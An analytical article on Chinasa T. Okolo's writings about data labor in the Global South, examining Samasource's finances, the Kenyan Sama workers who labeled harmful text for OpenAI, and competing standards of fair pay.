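# Chinasa T. Okolo on data labor and African data workers

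## Who Okolo is and what data workers do

Chinasa T. Okolo is a computer scientist and AI policy researcher who writes mainly about how African countries take part in AI and might govern it. Since 2021, a smaller part of that writing has covered data workers, the people companies pay to label, check or filter the data that AI systems and online platforms use. Many of them live in the Global South, which in Okolo's usage means Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Oceania and much of Asia.

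Some data workers are data labelers, who attach the right answer or category to an image, text or recording so that a model can learn from it. Others are content moderators, who review posts and images and remove what a platform does not allow. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), by Aapti Institute, an Indian research institute, and GIZ, the German development agency, covers both groups as parts of the same international supply chains. This makes sense because the two jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

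### Career and writings

Okolo studied for a doctorate in computer science at Cornell University from 2018 to 2023, doing fieldwork with frontline health workers in rural India on how they understood and valued AI tools. Okolo's published CV lists a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, starting in August 2023. Brookings now lists Okolo as a former fellow. Okolo has also worked on AI strategies for the African Union and Nigeria's federal government, so some of the policy advice in these texts comes from someone who has helped draft policy.

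Okolo founded and now runs Technecultura, a research institute that works on global equity in AI, and also has a role at the United Nations. Sources describe the UN role slightly differently. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, gave Okolo's title as policy specialist at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies when it published an interview with Okolo in *Multilateralism* (2026), and Okolo's personal website uses nearly the same title. Lawfare lists Okolo as an "AI policy advisor", while the Social Science Research Council says Okolo consults for the UN and the World Bank. It isn't clear from these descriptions whether the UN work is a staff post or a consultancy.

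The writing on data labor consists of six texts, three of which Okolo co-wrote. The earliest, from the Cornell years, is *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development* (Chan, Okolo and colleagues, 2021), which argued that hiring more people from the Global South does little about inequality while the power to direct AI stays elsewhere. Its four authors (Alan Chan, Okolo, Zachary Terner and Angelina Wang) contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, so no claim in the paper can be attributed to Okolo in particular. Okolo later reworked much of the paper alone in *Addressing global inequity in AI development* (2023), a chapter for an academic handbook. Some paragraphs carry over almost word for word, and the credit for any sentence that appears in both texts belongs to all four authors.

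The third text, *AI in the Global South* (2023), which Okolo wrote for Brookings that November, covers electricity, internet access, research labs and digital skills, with only a few sentences on data labor. Okolo notes that companies such as Sama and Scale AI rely on workers from the Global South, that recent coverage had described harm to data workers and moderators in East Africa and South Asia who saw graphic content, and that this exploitation might continue or get worse. As a remedy, Okolo recommends in general terms that governments draft AI strategies and put them into force, but does not yet discuss wages, contracts or unions.

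*Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024), published in October 2024, was the first of these texts to focus entirely on data workers. It discusses Kenyan workers who had labeled text for OpenAI and calls for fair pay. Marie Tano was then a technology ethics fellow at Stanford. *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Okolo, 2024), a policy report for a German political foundation, followed two months later. It again has only a few sentences on annotators and moderators, this time in Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines. The sixth text, *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025), was written with Michelle Du, a former Brookings research intern, and covers subcontracting, who is responsible for working conditions, and automation.

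Okolo's 2026 publications are mostly about subjects other than data work. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) is about who gets to shape the rules for AI. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026), published in April, covers the continent's AI talent, computing power, minerals and foreign investors but doesn't mention data workers. This is a little surprising given Okolo's earlier work, since data work is one of the main ways Africans already take part in building AI. The AI Now interview is about the influence of large technology companies on policy. The interview about data workers in that series, *Human Capital* (AI Now Institute), is with Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. The October 2025 article therefore seems to be Okolo's latest statement on data workers.

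### What kind of evidence these texts offer

None of these texts reports any fieldwork by Okolo with data workers. Their arguments rest on other people's evidence. Chan and colleagues took their figure for Kenyan earnings from the BBC, Okolo and Tano relied on TIME magazine and MIT Technology Review, and Du and Okolo drew on surveys by two research groups, Fairwork and Equidem. This is normal in policy writing, but it makes each claim about pay or trauma only as reliable as the report or survey behind it. If three articles repeated the same TIME investigation, they would still count as one source.

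Chan and colleagues acknowledged a related weakness. All four had studied and were working at North American institutions, and they said there were voices they had not heard. By contrast, five members of the African Content Moderators Union co-wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues, 2025). People who have done the job can describe it from experience, though they also have a stake in the dispute.

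Brookings takes donations from companies that buy data work and discloses them under each article. The donors listed are Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft for Okolo's November 2023 article; Amazon and Microsoft for Okolo and Tano's; and Meta, Google and Amazon for Du and Okolo's. Brookings describes them all as general, unrestricted donors and states that the donations did not influence the findings. Okolo's website also lists Google as a funder of Okolo's research. It is hard to see where the donations might have softened the articles, because the published criticism goes against the donors' interests. Okolo and Tano name Amazon's labeling platform as one of the places companies send this work, and Du and Okolo discuss lawsuits against Meta. However, readers can't see what an author chose to leave out.

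Okolo joined the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2024. The British government commissioned the report, a survey of research on advanced AI, after its 2023 summit on AI safety. The January 2025 edition discusses "ghost work", a term that Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri coined for paid human work that the users of a technology do not see. In its treatment of the global divide in AI research and development, the report describes ghost work as the lower-level labor that companies hand to people in poorer countries.

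The evidence doesn't support crediting this passage to Okolo. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, Okolo (2024) described contributing to the interim edition of May 2024 on bias, the underrepresentation of non-Western languages and cultures, and how this underrepresentation adds to the AI divide. That description doesn't mention ghost work. Okolo may have contributed to the later passage, since the topics are similar, but dozens of people wrote that report.

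### From a passage of text to a filter

Suppose an AI company wants its chatbot to stop producing graphic descriptions of violence. A threat, a news report and a scene from a crime novel can all use the same words, so a list of banned words won't work. The company builds a filter, a second model that learns the difference from examples. Someone has to supply those examples and label them correctly.

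Okolo and Tano divide this pipeline into collection, preparation, labeling and verification. The following example traces a forum post describing a stabbing through a simplified version of the pipeline.

1. The client company (the AI company that is buying the work) collects the passage along with many thousands of others. It removes duplicates and cuts long texts into pieces that a person can read quickly.
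2. The client writes instructions. These name the categories, perhaps "violence", "threat", "sexual content" and "none of these", and explain what to do with borderline cases.
3. The client sends the passages to an outsourcing firm, a company that employs data workers and sells their work. The firm loads the passages into its software and divides them among the people on shift.
4. A worker opens the passage, reads it, chooses "violence" and moves on to the next one.
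5. A second person checks the choice, or the firm gives the same passage to several workers and compares their answers. The firm then returns the passage to the client with its label.
6. The client trains the filter. For each passage the filter produces a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the passage is to be violent. If it gives the stabbing 0.3 and the worker's label amounts to 1, the training procedure adjusts the filter so that its next estimate comes out higher.

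After enough examples, the filter can score passages that no worker has read. The client picks a cut-off, say 0.8, and the system blocks any chatbot answer that scores above it. The client can also run the filter over the chatbot's training text and remove the worst passages before training.

The fourth step matters most for the worker. To label the passage about the stabbing, a person has to read it, and then read the next one. By TIME's account, which Okolo and Tano repeat, the Kenyan workers on the OpenAI project labeled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. That leaves between two and four minutes for each passage, before any breaks. Users of the finished chatbot don't see this work, and Chan and colleagues note that labelers frequently don't know what their work is for.

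Content moderators, like labelers, start by reading. When a user reports a post on a social network, or software flags it, a moderator decides whether it stays up. Unlike a labeler's decision, the moderator's takes effect at once, but the platform can also keep it and use it later as a training label. The moderator has then done a labeler's job as well, which is why the same person may be called a "labeler" in one article and a "moderator" in another.

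Some data work involves no disturbing material, such as drawing boxes around pedestrians in street scenes for a self-driving car. People also judge the output of finished models. For example, they read two answers to the same question and mark the better one, and the company uses their choices to train the model further. AFP (2025) reported on work done both before and after training and quoted the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has interviewed data workers from 30 countries. He thinks new generative models will need human-verified data "for as long as it's based on automated ...".

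### Employees and platform workers

The stabbing passage went to an outsourcing firm, but the client could have put it on a labeling platform, a website that hands out small paid tasks. The choice makes little difference to the filter but changes almost everything about the worker's job. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* gives an example of each arrangement. Sama employs workers to deliver services to Meta, while Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, treats its workers as independent contractors and pays them by the task.

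An employee of an outsourcing firm earns a wage and usually works shifts. The firm signs separate contracts with the client and the worker, and no contract connects the worker to the client. The worker can in principle invoke the country's employment law, including its minimum wage, but even basic paperwork can be missing. Oyange and co-authors (2026) studied moderators at outsourcing firms in Kenya and Nigeria, and used European data protection law to request employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that the firms had never given the workers.

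A worker on a platform opens an account, looks for a task, does it and waits for the buyer to accept it. Chan and colleagues describe this process on Amazon Mechanical Turk, probably the best-known platform. Buyers there can set any price down to one cent, reject finished work, and advertise a task as much shorter than it is. Workers earn nothing for the time they spend searching for tasks or doing work that the buyer rejects. American law treats them as independent contractors, so the federal minimum wage does not protect them.

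In a hypothetical case, a task pays five cents and takes one minute, which works out to $3 an hour. If the worker needs another 30 seconds to find each task, and buyers reject one task in ten, the worker actually earns $1.80 an hour. The worker also has to pay for the computer and the internet connection, according to a guest article on NextBillion that argues for formal employment. If the platform closes, the worker loses the income overnight.

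Mechanical Turk is a poor guide to African data work because few of its workers are African. Findings about it show what a buyer on a platform can do, but not what a labeler in Nairobi earns. Chan and colleagues cite a 2018 study for the claim that less than 2% of its workers come from the Global South. That figure can't include India, because they also say that the vast majority of workers come from the United States and India. At the time, the platform paid only into American bank accounts or in Amazon gift cards, which probably made it harder for Africans to join.

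Okolo and other writers on the subject have not always distinguished crowdsourcing from employment. The 2021 paper lists Samasource, now called Sama, with Scale AI among companies that "crowdsource" workers, although Sama is an employer. The distinction determines who owes the worker a wage, so it is worth checking for each company named.

It is hard to check which annotation services large AI companies use. According to the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which ones they had used to develop their AI models. SOMO had to map the suppliers from press reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications.

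## 2021 to 2023: why labeling jobs do not share AI's power or profits

When Sama, then called Samasource, raised money from investors in 2019, it said it was committed to "dignified digital work and paying living wages", according to ImpactAlpha's *Samasource raises $14.8 million to connect tech giants with Africa's data talent*. Labeling firms often present such jobs as a chance for poorer countries to take part in AI. Chan and colleagues accept that taking part brings some benefits but warn that it can also do harm.

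They first argue that labeling is repetitive, pays very little and offers "no room for upward mobility". Workers need few technical skills to start and don't learn any meaningful ones on the job. On anonymous platforms, workers also never get to know the clients, who might otherwise have offered training or better pay.

Meanwhile, the research and the decisions stay in rich countries. In a ranking of institutions by their papers at two leading machine learning conferences in 2020, eight of the top ten were American, and none of the top 100 was African or Latin American. Chan and colleagues also cite a Georgetown University count of 62 AI labs belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It found that 68% of the labs were outside the United States but 68% of the staff were inside it, and only four labs were in Africa. Chan and colleagues say the foreign labs had, on average, half as many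 staff as the American ones, but these percentages imply less than a quarter as many.

A company could hire thousands more labelers in Nairobi without giving Kenyans any more say over what it builds. Okolo and her co-authors borrow the term "participation-washing" from Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020) for projects that gain moral credit just because certain people took part. They want power redistributed so that people from the Global South do the research, manage the companies and decide which systems to build.

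### Eight dollars a day and $19 million

To show that the profits go elsewhere, Chan and colleagues note that Samasource workers earned around $8 a day while the company "made $19 million in 2019". In a 2023 chapter, Okolo keeps the $8 figure but replaces the $19 million with $25 million in revenue.

This compares one worker's daily pay with a whole company's annual income, so it doesn't show what share went to workers unless we know how many there were, and neither text gives that number. At $8 a day, a labeler working 250 days would earn $2,000 a year. Paying 12,500 labelers at that rate would have taken all of Samasource's $25 million, while paying 100 would have taken less than 1%.

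The Samasource nonprofit's 2018 tax filing lists 2,050 employees in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Civic Intelligence's copy, which is filed under the nonprofit's later name, *Leila Janah Foundation*. In late 2019 the Samasource company reported 2,091 full-time workers in Nairobi and 480 staff in Uganda, according to Moguldom's *Silicon Valley-Based AI Training Data Provider Raises $14.8M*.

| Year | Company income | Workers in East Africa | Their pay at $2,000 a year | Share of income |
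|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $19.2 million | 2,050 | $4.1 million | 21% |
| 2019 | $25 million | 2,571 | $5.1 million | 21% |

By this estimate, the African workforce received about a fifth of the company's income. The figure is rough because the headcounts probably include some managers, who would have earned more. The $8 daily wage is also slightly low. The source cited for it, the BBC's *Why Big Tech pays poor Kenyans to teach self-driving cars* (2018), gives around $9, which would raise the shares to 24% and 23%.

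A more serious error is that the $19 million was revenue for 2018, not profit for 2019, according to the tax filing. The surplus for 2018 was about $1 million. ProPublica's collection of the nonprofit's filings, *Leila Janah Foundation*, shows only $847,053 in revenue for 2019, because by then the labeling business had moved into a for-profit company. That move happened during 2018, so even the 2018 figures may not cover a full twelve months. The wrong year may have come from the source the paper cites, Cause IQ's *Leila Janah Foundation*, which gives December 2019 as the date the tax authority received the 2018 filing.

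The mistake matters because the paper later describes a "massive profit disparity". If Samasource had divided its entire 2018 surplus among the 2,050 African workers, each would have received about $494, or roughly $2 more per working day. Their pay would have risen by 25%, but their position in the industry would have stayed the same.

The salaries in the same filing support the authors' argument better than the profits do. Besides the African workforce, Civic Intelligence lists 73 employees and $6.2 million for salaries, benefits and payroll taxes, or about $85,000 per person. The African workers' wages seem to come from a separate $10 million that the nonprofit paid to its delivery centers, where people do the labeling. If so, the nonprofit spent more on those 73 employees than the estimated pay of all 2,050 workers in Africa.

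Samasource was also only a middleman. Its clients included Google and Microsoft, and companies like these make most of the money in AI. Chan and colleagues write that labelers get a "disproportionately tiny portion" of the profits from building AI systems. This is plausible, but measuring it would require knowing how much the labels contributed to a client's profits, and the Samasource figures don't include that.

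The authors concede that $8 a day may be a living wage in some areas, meaning enough for a decent basic standard of living. The BBC article calls $9 a living wage outright but doesn't explain the calculation. Samasource aimed to recruit people who had been earning about $2 a day or less. Leila Janah, its founder and chief executive at the time, told the BBC that paying substantially more would "distort local labour markets" and could push up the cost of housing and food where the workers lived. Some 2,000 salaries seem unlikely to do that in a city of more than four million people, although they might in a single neighborhood. A wage can be enough to live on and still be a small share of what the work brings in, so the concession doesn't undermine the argument about shares, but it does weaken any claim that these jobs make people poorer.

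### The colonial analogy

Chan and colleagues see labeling as a continuation of colonial history. European powers took labor and raw materials from their colonies and largely kept colonized people out of banking, insurance, industry and trade, so most of the wealth ended up in Europe. In their comparison, data is the raw material, labelers extract meaning from it, and foreign companies own the resulting models. They conclude that labeling is "no way out of a cycle of colonial dependence".

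Okolo's 2023 chapter adds the term "data colonialism", which comes from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2019). Okolo describes it as a system that exploits people through the production of data for technology. Couldry and Mejias were writing mainly about companies that capture data about everyone's daily life, which they compared to the seizure of land and resources. Applying their term to labelers stretches it a little, because labelers agree to do the work for a wage.

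The analogy describes the division of work well. The lower-paid work is in former colonies, and the ownership and better jobs are mostly abroad. People outside academia also see it this way. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes a gathering of Kenyan data labelers where a speaker named Angela recalled the British company that once ruled the region and said, "We are fighting the British imperialist companies of today."

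The colonial analogy is weaker when it comes to force. Colonial governments conquered territory and used taxes and coercion to make people work, whereas nobody forces Kenyans to apply to Sama. CBS News interviewed Naftali Wambalo, a father of two with a mathematics degree, who was "elated" to find this kind of work in Nairobi. Kenya's president, William Ruto, has offered technology companies financial incentives to come. Defenders of the analogy can reply that when jobs are scarce, a person's decision to take one is little evidence that its terms are fair. That seems right, and a mathematics graduate drawing boxes around objects in photographs is arguably an example of what Chan and colleagues criticize. But people who want a job and would be worse off without it are in a different position from people under colonial rule, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

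Another difficulty is that the paper's hourly wage figures come from Mechanical Turk, where a 2018 study found median earnings of about $2 an hour and only 4% of workers earning more than the American federal minimum of $7.25. Since most of the platform's workers lived in the United States and India, many Americans must have earned less than their own country's minimum wage. Weak bargaining power and a gap in employment law can apparently produce very low pay without any colonial relationship. The authors say it is "easy to imagine" similar or worse conditions in the Global South. Their Samasource figure supports them on pay, since $8 for the eight-hour shift that the BBC described is $1 an hour before adjusting for the cost of living.

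### Barriers to entry

Some people can't get this work because they can't afford the computer and internet connection that platforms require. Chan and colleagues point out that people in the Global South pay more for internet access than people in richer countries. Workers also need a way to collect their pay, which Mechanical Turk made difficult by limiting payment to American bank accounts and gift cards.

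Okolo and Tano described several more barriers in 2024. Cross-border transfers can be slow, and the fees reduce already small earnings. Identity checks can shut out people who lack the right documents or access to a bank. Some clients also assume that African workers are careless or not used to computers. To get around this, some workers use a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes their internet connection appear to come from another country. As a result, nobody can be sure how many Africans work on these platforms.

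Outsourcing firms solve some of these problems by providing the computer and the connection, but applicants still have to know how to use them. In Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi, the BBC found that young people were at ease with smartphones but often struggled with a keyboard and mouse. The course that prepared them for firms like Samasource cost 500 shillings (about $5), which is two and a half days' income for someone living on $2 a day.

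Labeling jobs can lead nowhere and still be worth making easier to get, since a dead-end job can be better than the alternatives. But removing the barriers to these jobs would only bring more people into labeling, so the 2021 paper also proposes a different kind of work.

### Import substitution for AI

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments should favor building and researching AI models over labeling data for them. They propose doing this through import substitution, in which a country replaces imports with goods it makes itself. The government restricts or taxes the imports, subsidizes a few chosen industries, and invests in education and infrastructure. Once the local firms can compete internationally, it withdraws the support.

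For AI, import substitution could include state funding for training, infrastructure and local developers, and limits on foreign companies' participation in and profit from AI work in the country. Suppose Kenya's agriculture ministry wants a model that spots crop disease in photographs. If it bought one from an American company, the fees and the experience would both go abroad. Under import substitution, it would pay a Kenyan firm to build the model, perhaps with foreign help at first, and accept that early versions might be worse or cost more.

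The precedent is South Korea, which was far poorer than the United States in the 1960s and had narrowed the gap considerably by 2000. The paper cites Samsung and the steelmaker POSCO as successes of this policy. It says the policy requires enough agricultural production, skilled people, careful management of foreign currency reserves, and a state able to coordinate with private firms, and that without these a country can end up with less industry than it started with. The paper also anticipates new difficulties for an AI version but doesn't specify them.

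One such difficulty is probably that AI services arrive over the internet, so a government would find them harder to tax or keep out than imported televisions. The Korean example is also less clear-cut than the paper suggests. South Korea pushed its protected firms to export, and economists still disagree about how much of their success came from protection. The proposal looks more convincing for models that serve local needs, such as speech recognition in African languages, than for competing with the largest American and Chinese developers.

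African researchers were already working in this direction. The paper quotes Masakhane, a grassroots group that develops language technology for African languages and describes its members as "not just annotators or translators". Such groups don't depend on import restrictions, though they could benefit from the public funding.

Okolo's 2023 chapter drops the import substitution proposal without explanation. Its reference list still includes several works on industrial policy, so the proposal was probably in an earlier draft. Okolo recommends paying labelers more, protecting them in law, teaching them skills beyond labeling, and opening model development, research and management jobs to them. Some of this advice was also in the 2021 paper. Okolo makes a better case for inclusion in the chapter than in the paper, noting that labelers from more varied backgrounds could dilute the shared biases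 that end up in a dataset.

### Whether labelers move up

The strongest objection to the 2021 argument is that labeling might be the first step into the industry. South Korea itself exported wigs and textiles before it exported cars and computer chips. On this view, a country that turns away low-paid digital work to pursue model development may get neither. Labeling could give firms the experienced staff, contacts and reputation with foreign clients that they need.

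Okolo's writing is not entirely consistent on whether labeling offers career advancement. The 2023 chapter repeats the claim that labeling leaves no room to move up, while Okolo and Tano call data work an "enticing opportunity" for career advancement in African economies that don't have enough jobs. They may mean only that it looks that way to applicants, since the same article then lists the obstacles.

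Samasource told the BBC that about 84% of the former workers it surveyed had gone on to more formal work or higher education. In its 2015 tax filing, also on Civic Intelligence, it reported that former workers were earning 3.7 times their old income by the third year after they left. Both numbers come from the company's own surveys and have no comparison group, and people in their twenties tend to earn more over time anyway. The starting incomes were also very low. For someone who had earned $2 a day, 3.7 times as much is $7.40, no more than Samasource itself was paying a few years later.

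Better evidence comes from a trial of Sama's job program. In *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) found substantial income gains even among people who had since left the company, although those who got a job there and then left were not a random group. This counts against the claim that the work leads nowhere, at least for employees of this one firm. The finding applies much less to people on labeling platforms, who have no manager to promote them and often no employer to name on a job application.

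None of these figures shows labelers becoming engineers, researchers or managers in AI, which is the kind of mobility that Chan and colleagues care about. A former labeler who gets a better-paid job in a bank has moved up, but that gives Kenya no more influence over AI. Labeling jobs are also not very secure, which makes promotion from them less likely. Sama planned to cut more than 1,000 jobs after Meta ended a contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1000 jobs*.

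## 2023 to 2024: Kenyan workers for OpenAI and the demand for fair pay

The main example in Okolo and Tano's October 2024 article is a team of Kenyans who labeled text for OpenAI. The details come from Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, which TIME published in January 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers.

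### The work for OpenAI

OpenAI wanted to build a filter for violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama in Nairobi under three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided around three dozen people into three teams, one for each subject. Some of the passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail.

Accounts differ on how much the workers had to read. The figure of 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, each from about 100 to well over 1,000 words long, came from three workers who spoke to Perrigo. Sama said the number was 70. Mophat Okinyi, a former worker, put it at up to 700 a day in the Guardian's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* (Rowe, 2023), published that August. Sama's figure allows nearly eight minutes per passage. Okinyi's allows only 46 seconds, so it is possible only if most of the passages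 were short. Okolo and Tano don't mention Sama's lower figure.

All four of the workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They were entitled to see counselors but said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because Sama was pressing them to be more productive. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and had understood that workers could opt out without penalty. Four interviews can't show how common the harm was. Okinyi and three others later made similar complaints in a petition to the Kenyan government, but they were also self-selected.

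In February 2022 Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI in a separate pilot, and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began, while OpenAI called it a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images in those categories. Sama then canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Four employees said their managers instead attributed the cancellation to bad publicity from an earlier TIME report on Sama's moderators for Facebook.

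Most of the labelers moved to projects that paid less, and others lost their jobs. One recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the workers answered that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families."

### Where the $12.50 went

OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Junior labelers, who made up most of the team, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The quality analysts who checked their work could take home up to $2. The lowest-paid labelers received about 11% of the fee, and the best-paid analysts received 16%.

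Sama gave a higher range of $1.46 to $3.74, or 12% to 30% of the fee, but declined to say which jobs paid near the top. The fee seems well established, because CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* also cites documents showing $12.50. OpenAI told TheWrap that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. If OpenAI meant the workers, it had mistaken the fee for their wage. A former worker named Mathenge told the same outlet that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. That roughly matches the basic salary of $170 a month without the $70 monthly bonus for handling explicit material.

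According to Sama, the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the quality analysts and team leaders. The 11% figure therefore understates the share that went to staff. Suppose Sama billed OpenAI only for the labelers' hours, and one analyst earning $2 an hour checked the work of five labelers earning $1.44. Of each $12.50, $1.44 would have gone to the labeler and 40 cents to the analyst, a total of 15% before taxes and benefits. Not all of the remaining 85% was profit, but Sama has not published a breakdown, so nobody outside the company can say how much was.

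At $12.50 an hour, the contract total of $200,000 covers 16,000 hours, or only about 49 shifts for each of three dozen people, but the contracts were supposed to run for about a year. Perhaps most of the team worked on the project only part of the time, or OpenAI did not pay that rate for every hour they worked.

### What Okolo and Tano ask for

Okolo and Tano use the case to show that data work in poorer countries is largely unregulated, though they don't mention the $12.50 fee or name Sama. They direct their demands at three groups.

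The article calls on governments in the Global South to set and enforce clear standards for wages, job security and working conditions in data annotation. It also calls on companies and research organizations that use annotators to support local groups and unions.

The US government should rewrite its labor laws to fit data work, which often involves irregular hours and platforms that existing law doesn't cover well. It should also strengthen privacy law so that people can find out how companies use their data, have it deleted, and receive royalties when it helps train a model. These reforms would mostly benefit people in the United States. Okolo and Tano expect other countries to copy the reforms, but they give no example of one that has.

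The article's most important demand for workers in Kenya is that American firms that outsource data work follow US standards for "wages, working conditions, and worker rights", even where local law requires less. These firms should also treat annotators as collaborators who help write the labeling instructions. The article doesn't specify an amount for fair pay, and the possible amounts differ widely.

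### Four possible meanings of fair pay

The lowest standard is the legal minimum, which is hard to determine because Kenya has no single minimum wage. Perrigo compares the labelers with receptionists in Nairobi, whose minimum was $1.52 an hour. But Atkin and colleagues put Sama's average monthly package, including benefits, at $301 and call this about 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, which implies a minimum of only about $120 a month. Whether the OpenAI labelers earned less than the minimum therefore depends on which occupation is the right comparison. Perrigo also compares their after-tax pay with a rate that is presumably before tax.

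A second standard is a living wage, which Sama estimated at 27,469 shillings a month for its Kenyan offices in 2022, according to Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) in *The poverty of ethical AI*. The junior labelers' basic salary of 21,000 shillings was 76% of that, and only the bonus Sama paid them for reading explicit material took them slightly above it. Sama's estimate is probably too low. Fairwork (2025), in *Fairwork AI Supply Chain Assessment*, points out that Sama leaves a worker's dependents out of the food costs, and that independent estimates including dependents are higher.

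Fair pay could also mean a fair share of what the client pays, which is why the $12.50 figure attracted so much attention. A fourth possible meaning is what the client would have to pay workers in its own country. The table compares some of these amounts, converting hourly rates to monthly pay based on a 45-hour week (195 hours a month).

| Monthly pay or standard | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Kenyan minimum wage implied by the $301 package | 120 |
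| Junior OpenAI labeler, basic salary | 170 |
| Sama's living wage estimate for Kenya, 2022 | 201 |
| Sama's lowest salary in Kenya, 2025 | 238 |
| Junior OpenAI labeler, salary plus explicit-content bonus | 240 |
| Minimum for a Nairobi receptionist | 296 |
| US federal minimum wage | 1,414 |

### American standards in Kenya

If American firms paid the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, Sama's lowest-paid workers would earn about six times what they do now. The cost would have been trivial for a client like OpenAI. Raising the pay for 16,000 hours of work from $1.32 to $7.25 an hour comes to about $95,000, at a time when OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion. Sama couldn't have met the demand unless its clients paid more. Raising 3,000 workers in Kenya from the 2025 pay floor to the American minimum would cost around $42 million a year, and Sama's entire revenue in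 2019 was $25 million.

Equal rights would be much cheaper than equal pay. A company could keep wages at a Kenyan level but follow American overtime rules, for example, which under federal law require one and a half times the normal rate after 40 hours a week. This would help people who worked unpaid Saturdays, as some Sama employees told Muldoon and colleagues they did. Okolo and Tano mention wages and rights together, so they appear to want both.

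American law is an odd model in some respects. It does not require private employers to give paid annual or maternity leave, while Kenyan law requires both. The US minimum wage also doesn't cover platform workers, so Kenyans on labeling platforms might gain no wage floor at all. The authors' proposal to reform US labor law could fix this, but until then the demand would help Sama's employees more than platform workers, who arguably need more help. A better demand would be to apply whichever country's rule is stronger and pay at least an independently calculated living wage.

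One objection to the demand for fair pay is that the work would go elsewhere. Nerima Wako-Ojiwa, a Kenyan civil rights activist who wants stronger labor laws, told CBS News that when Kenyans push for protections, many companies "shut down and they move to a neighboring country." Remotasks, Scale AI's labeling platform, closed in Kenya as workers there began complaining publicly. Muldoon and colleagues describe a market where small differences in cost can move a contract across the world.

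This objection is stronger against Kenyan regulation than against a standard that applies to the client wherever it hires. If OpenAI had to pay the same minimum everywhere, it would gain nothing by moving from Nairobi to Kampala. It could still buy less labeling, automate more of it, or hire people in the United States, and competitors from other countries could keep paying Kenyan wages. If pay rose to six times the current level, some of this would surely happen. Smaller increases look affordable, since managers at Sama told Muldoon and colleagues that they already paid, or aimed to pay, 10% to 20% above the local market.

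Very high pay could also change who gets the jobs. Sama aimed to hire poor people, but managers in Gulu, in northern Uganda, already preferred university graduates because they learned faster. At $1,414 a month, many more graduates would apply.

### What a job at Sama does for people

The best evidence that these jobs help comes from a randomized trial by Atkin and colleagues, economists at MIT who partnered with Sama. The 1,115 participants had applied for a free ten-day course in digital skills, and most were young and from low-income parts of Nairobi. The researchers assigned 281 of them to get nothing, 286 to get the course, and 548 to get the course and a referral for a job at Sama. They surveyed the participants by phone after about 16 months and again after about two and a half years.

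By the final survey, people in the referral group were earning 37% more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Earnings were 60% higher for women and 26% higher for men. The referral group also rated their lives half a step higher on a ten-step scale. Only about half of this group ever worked at Sama, so the effect on those who did must have been larger, perhaps twice as large.

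People who took the course without a referral were earning no more than the control group after 16 months, and possibly less. The researchers suspect that some were waiting for technical jobs that never came. The men's earnings later recovered, mostly because they took other kinds of work, but the women's did not. This casts some doubt on Okolo and Tano's recommendation of more training, at least where there are no jobs afterwards.

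The trial is convincing evidence that a job at Sama was better than what these applicants would otherwise have had. It's less informative about whether the pay was fair. The referral group also worked 22% more hours than the control group, which suggests that earnings per hour rose by only about 12% and that much of the benefit came from having steady work. The projects Atkin and colleagues list involved tasks such as tagging images, and the researchers did not measure trauma, so their results don't show whether the OpenAI work was worth doing.

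### Fairwork's two assessments

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the Berlin Social Science Center, scores companies out of ten on whether their jobs meet fixed standards for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. For Fairwork's first study of Sama, in April and May 2023, Muldoon and colleagues conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers at three centers in Nairobi and Gulu.

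One Kenyan labeler's payslip listed a basic salary of 23,805 shillings, about 13% below Sama's living wage estimate. A manager said everyone reached the estimate once bonuses and benefits were included. Senior managers said yearly contracts were the norm, but most workers said theirs lasted one to three months. Between projects, Sama put workers "on the bench" without pay. Some interviewees said managers demanded sex in return for jobs. Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms still thought Sama was one of the better ones.

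Fairwork initially gave Sama 0 out of 10. Sama then promised to raise basic pay to the living wage, lengthen contracts and stop unpaid overtime, and by December its score was 5. In Fairwork's 2025 assessment, the score fell to 3. Fairwork could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments. Workers still reported unpaid overtime, and Sama had no permanent contracts, even for people who had worked there for years. Sama had raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings, and Fairwork accepted that all Sama's workers earned more than the legal minimum.

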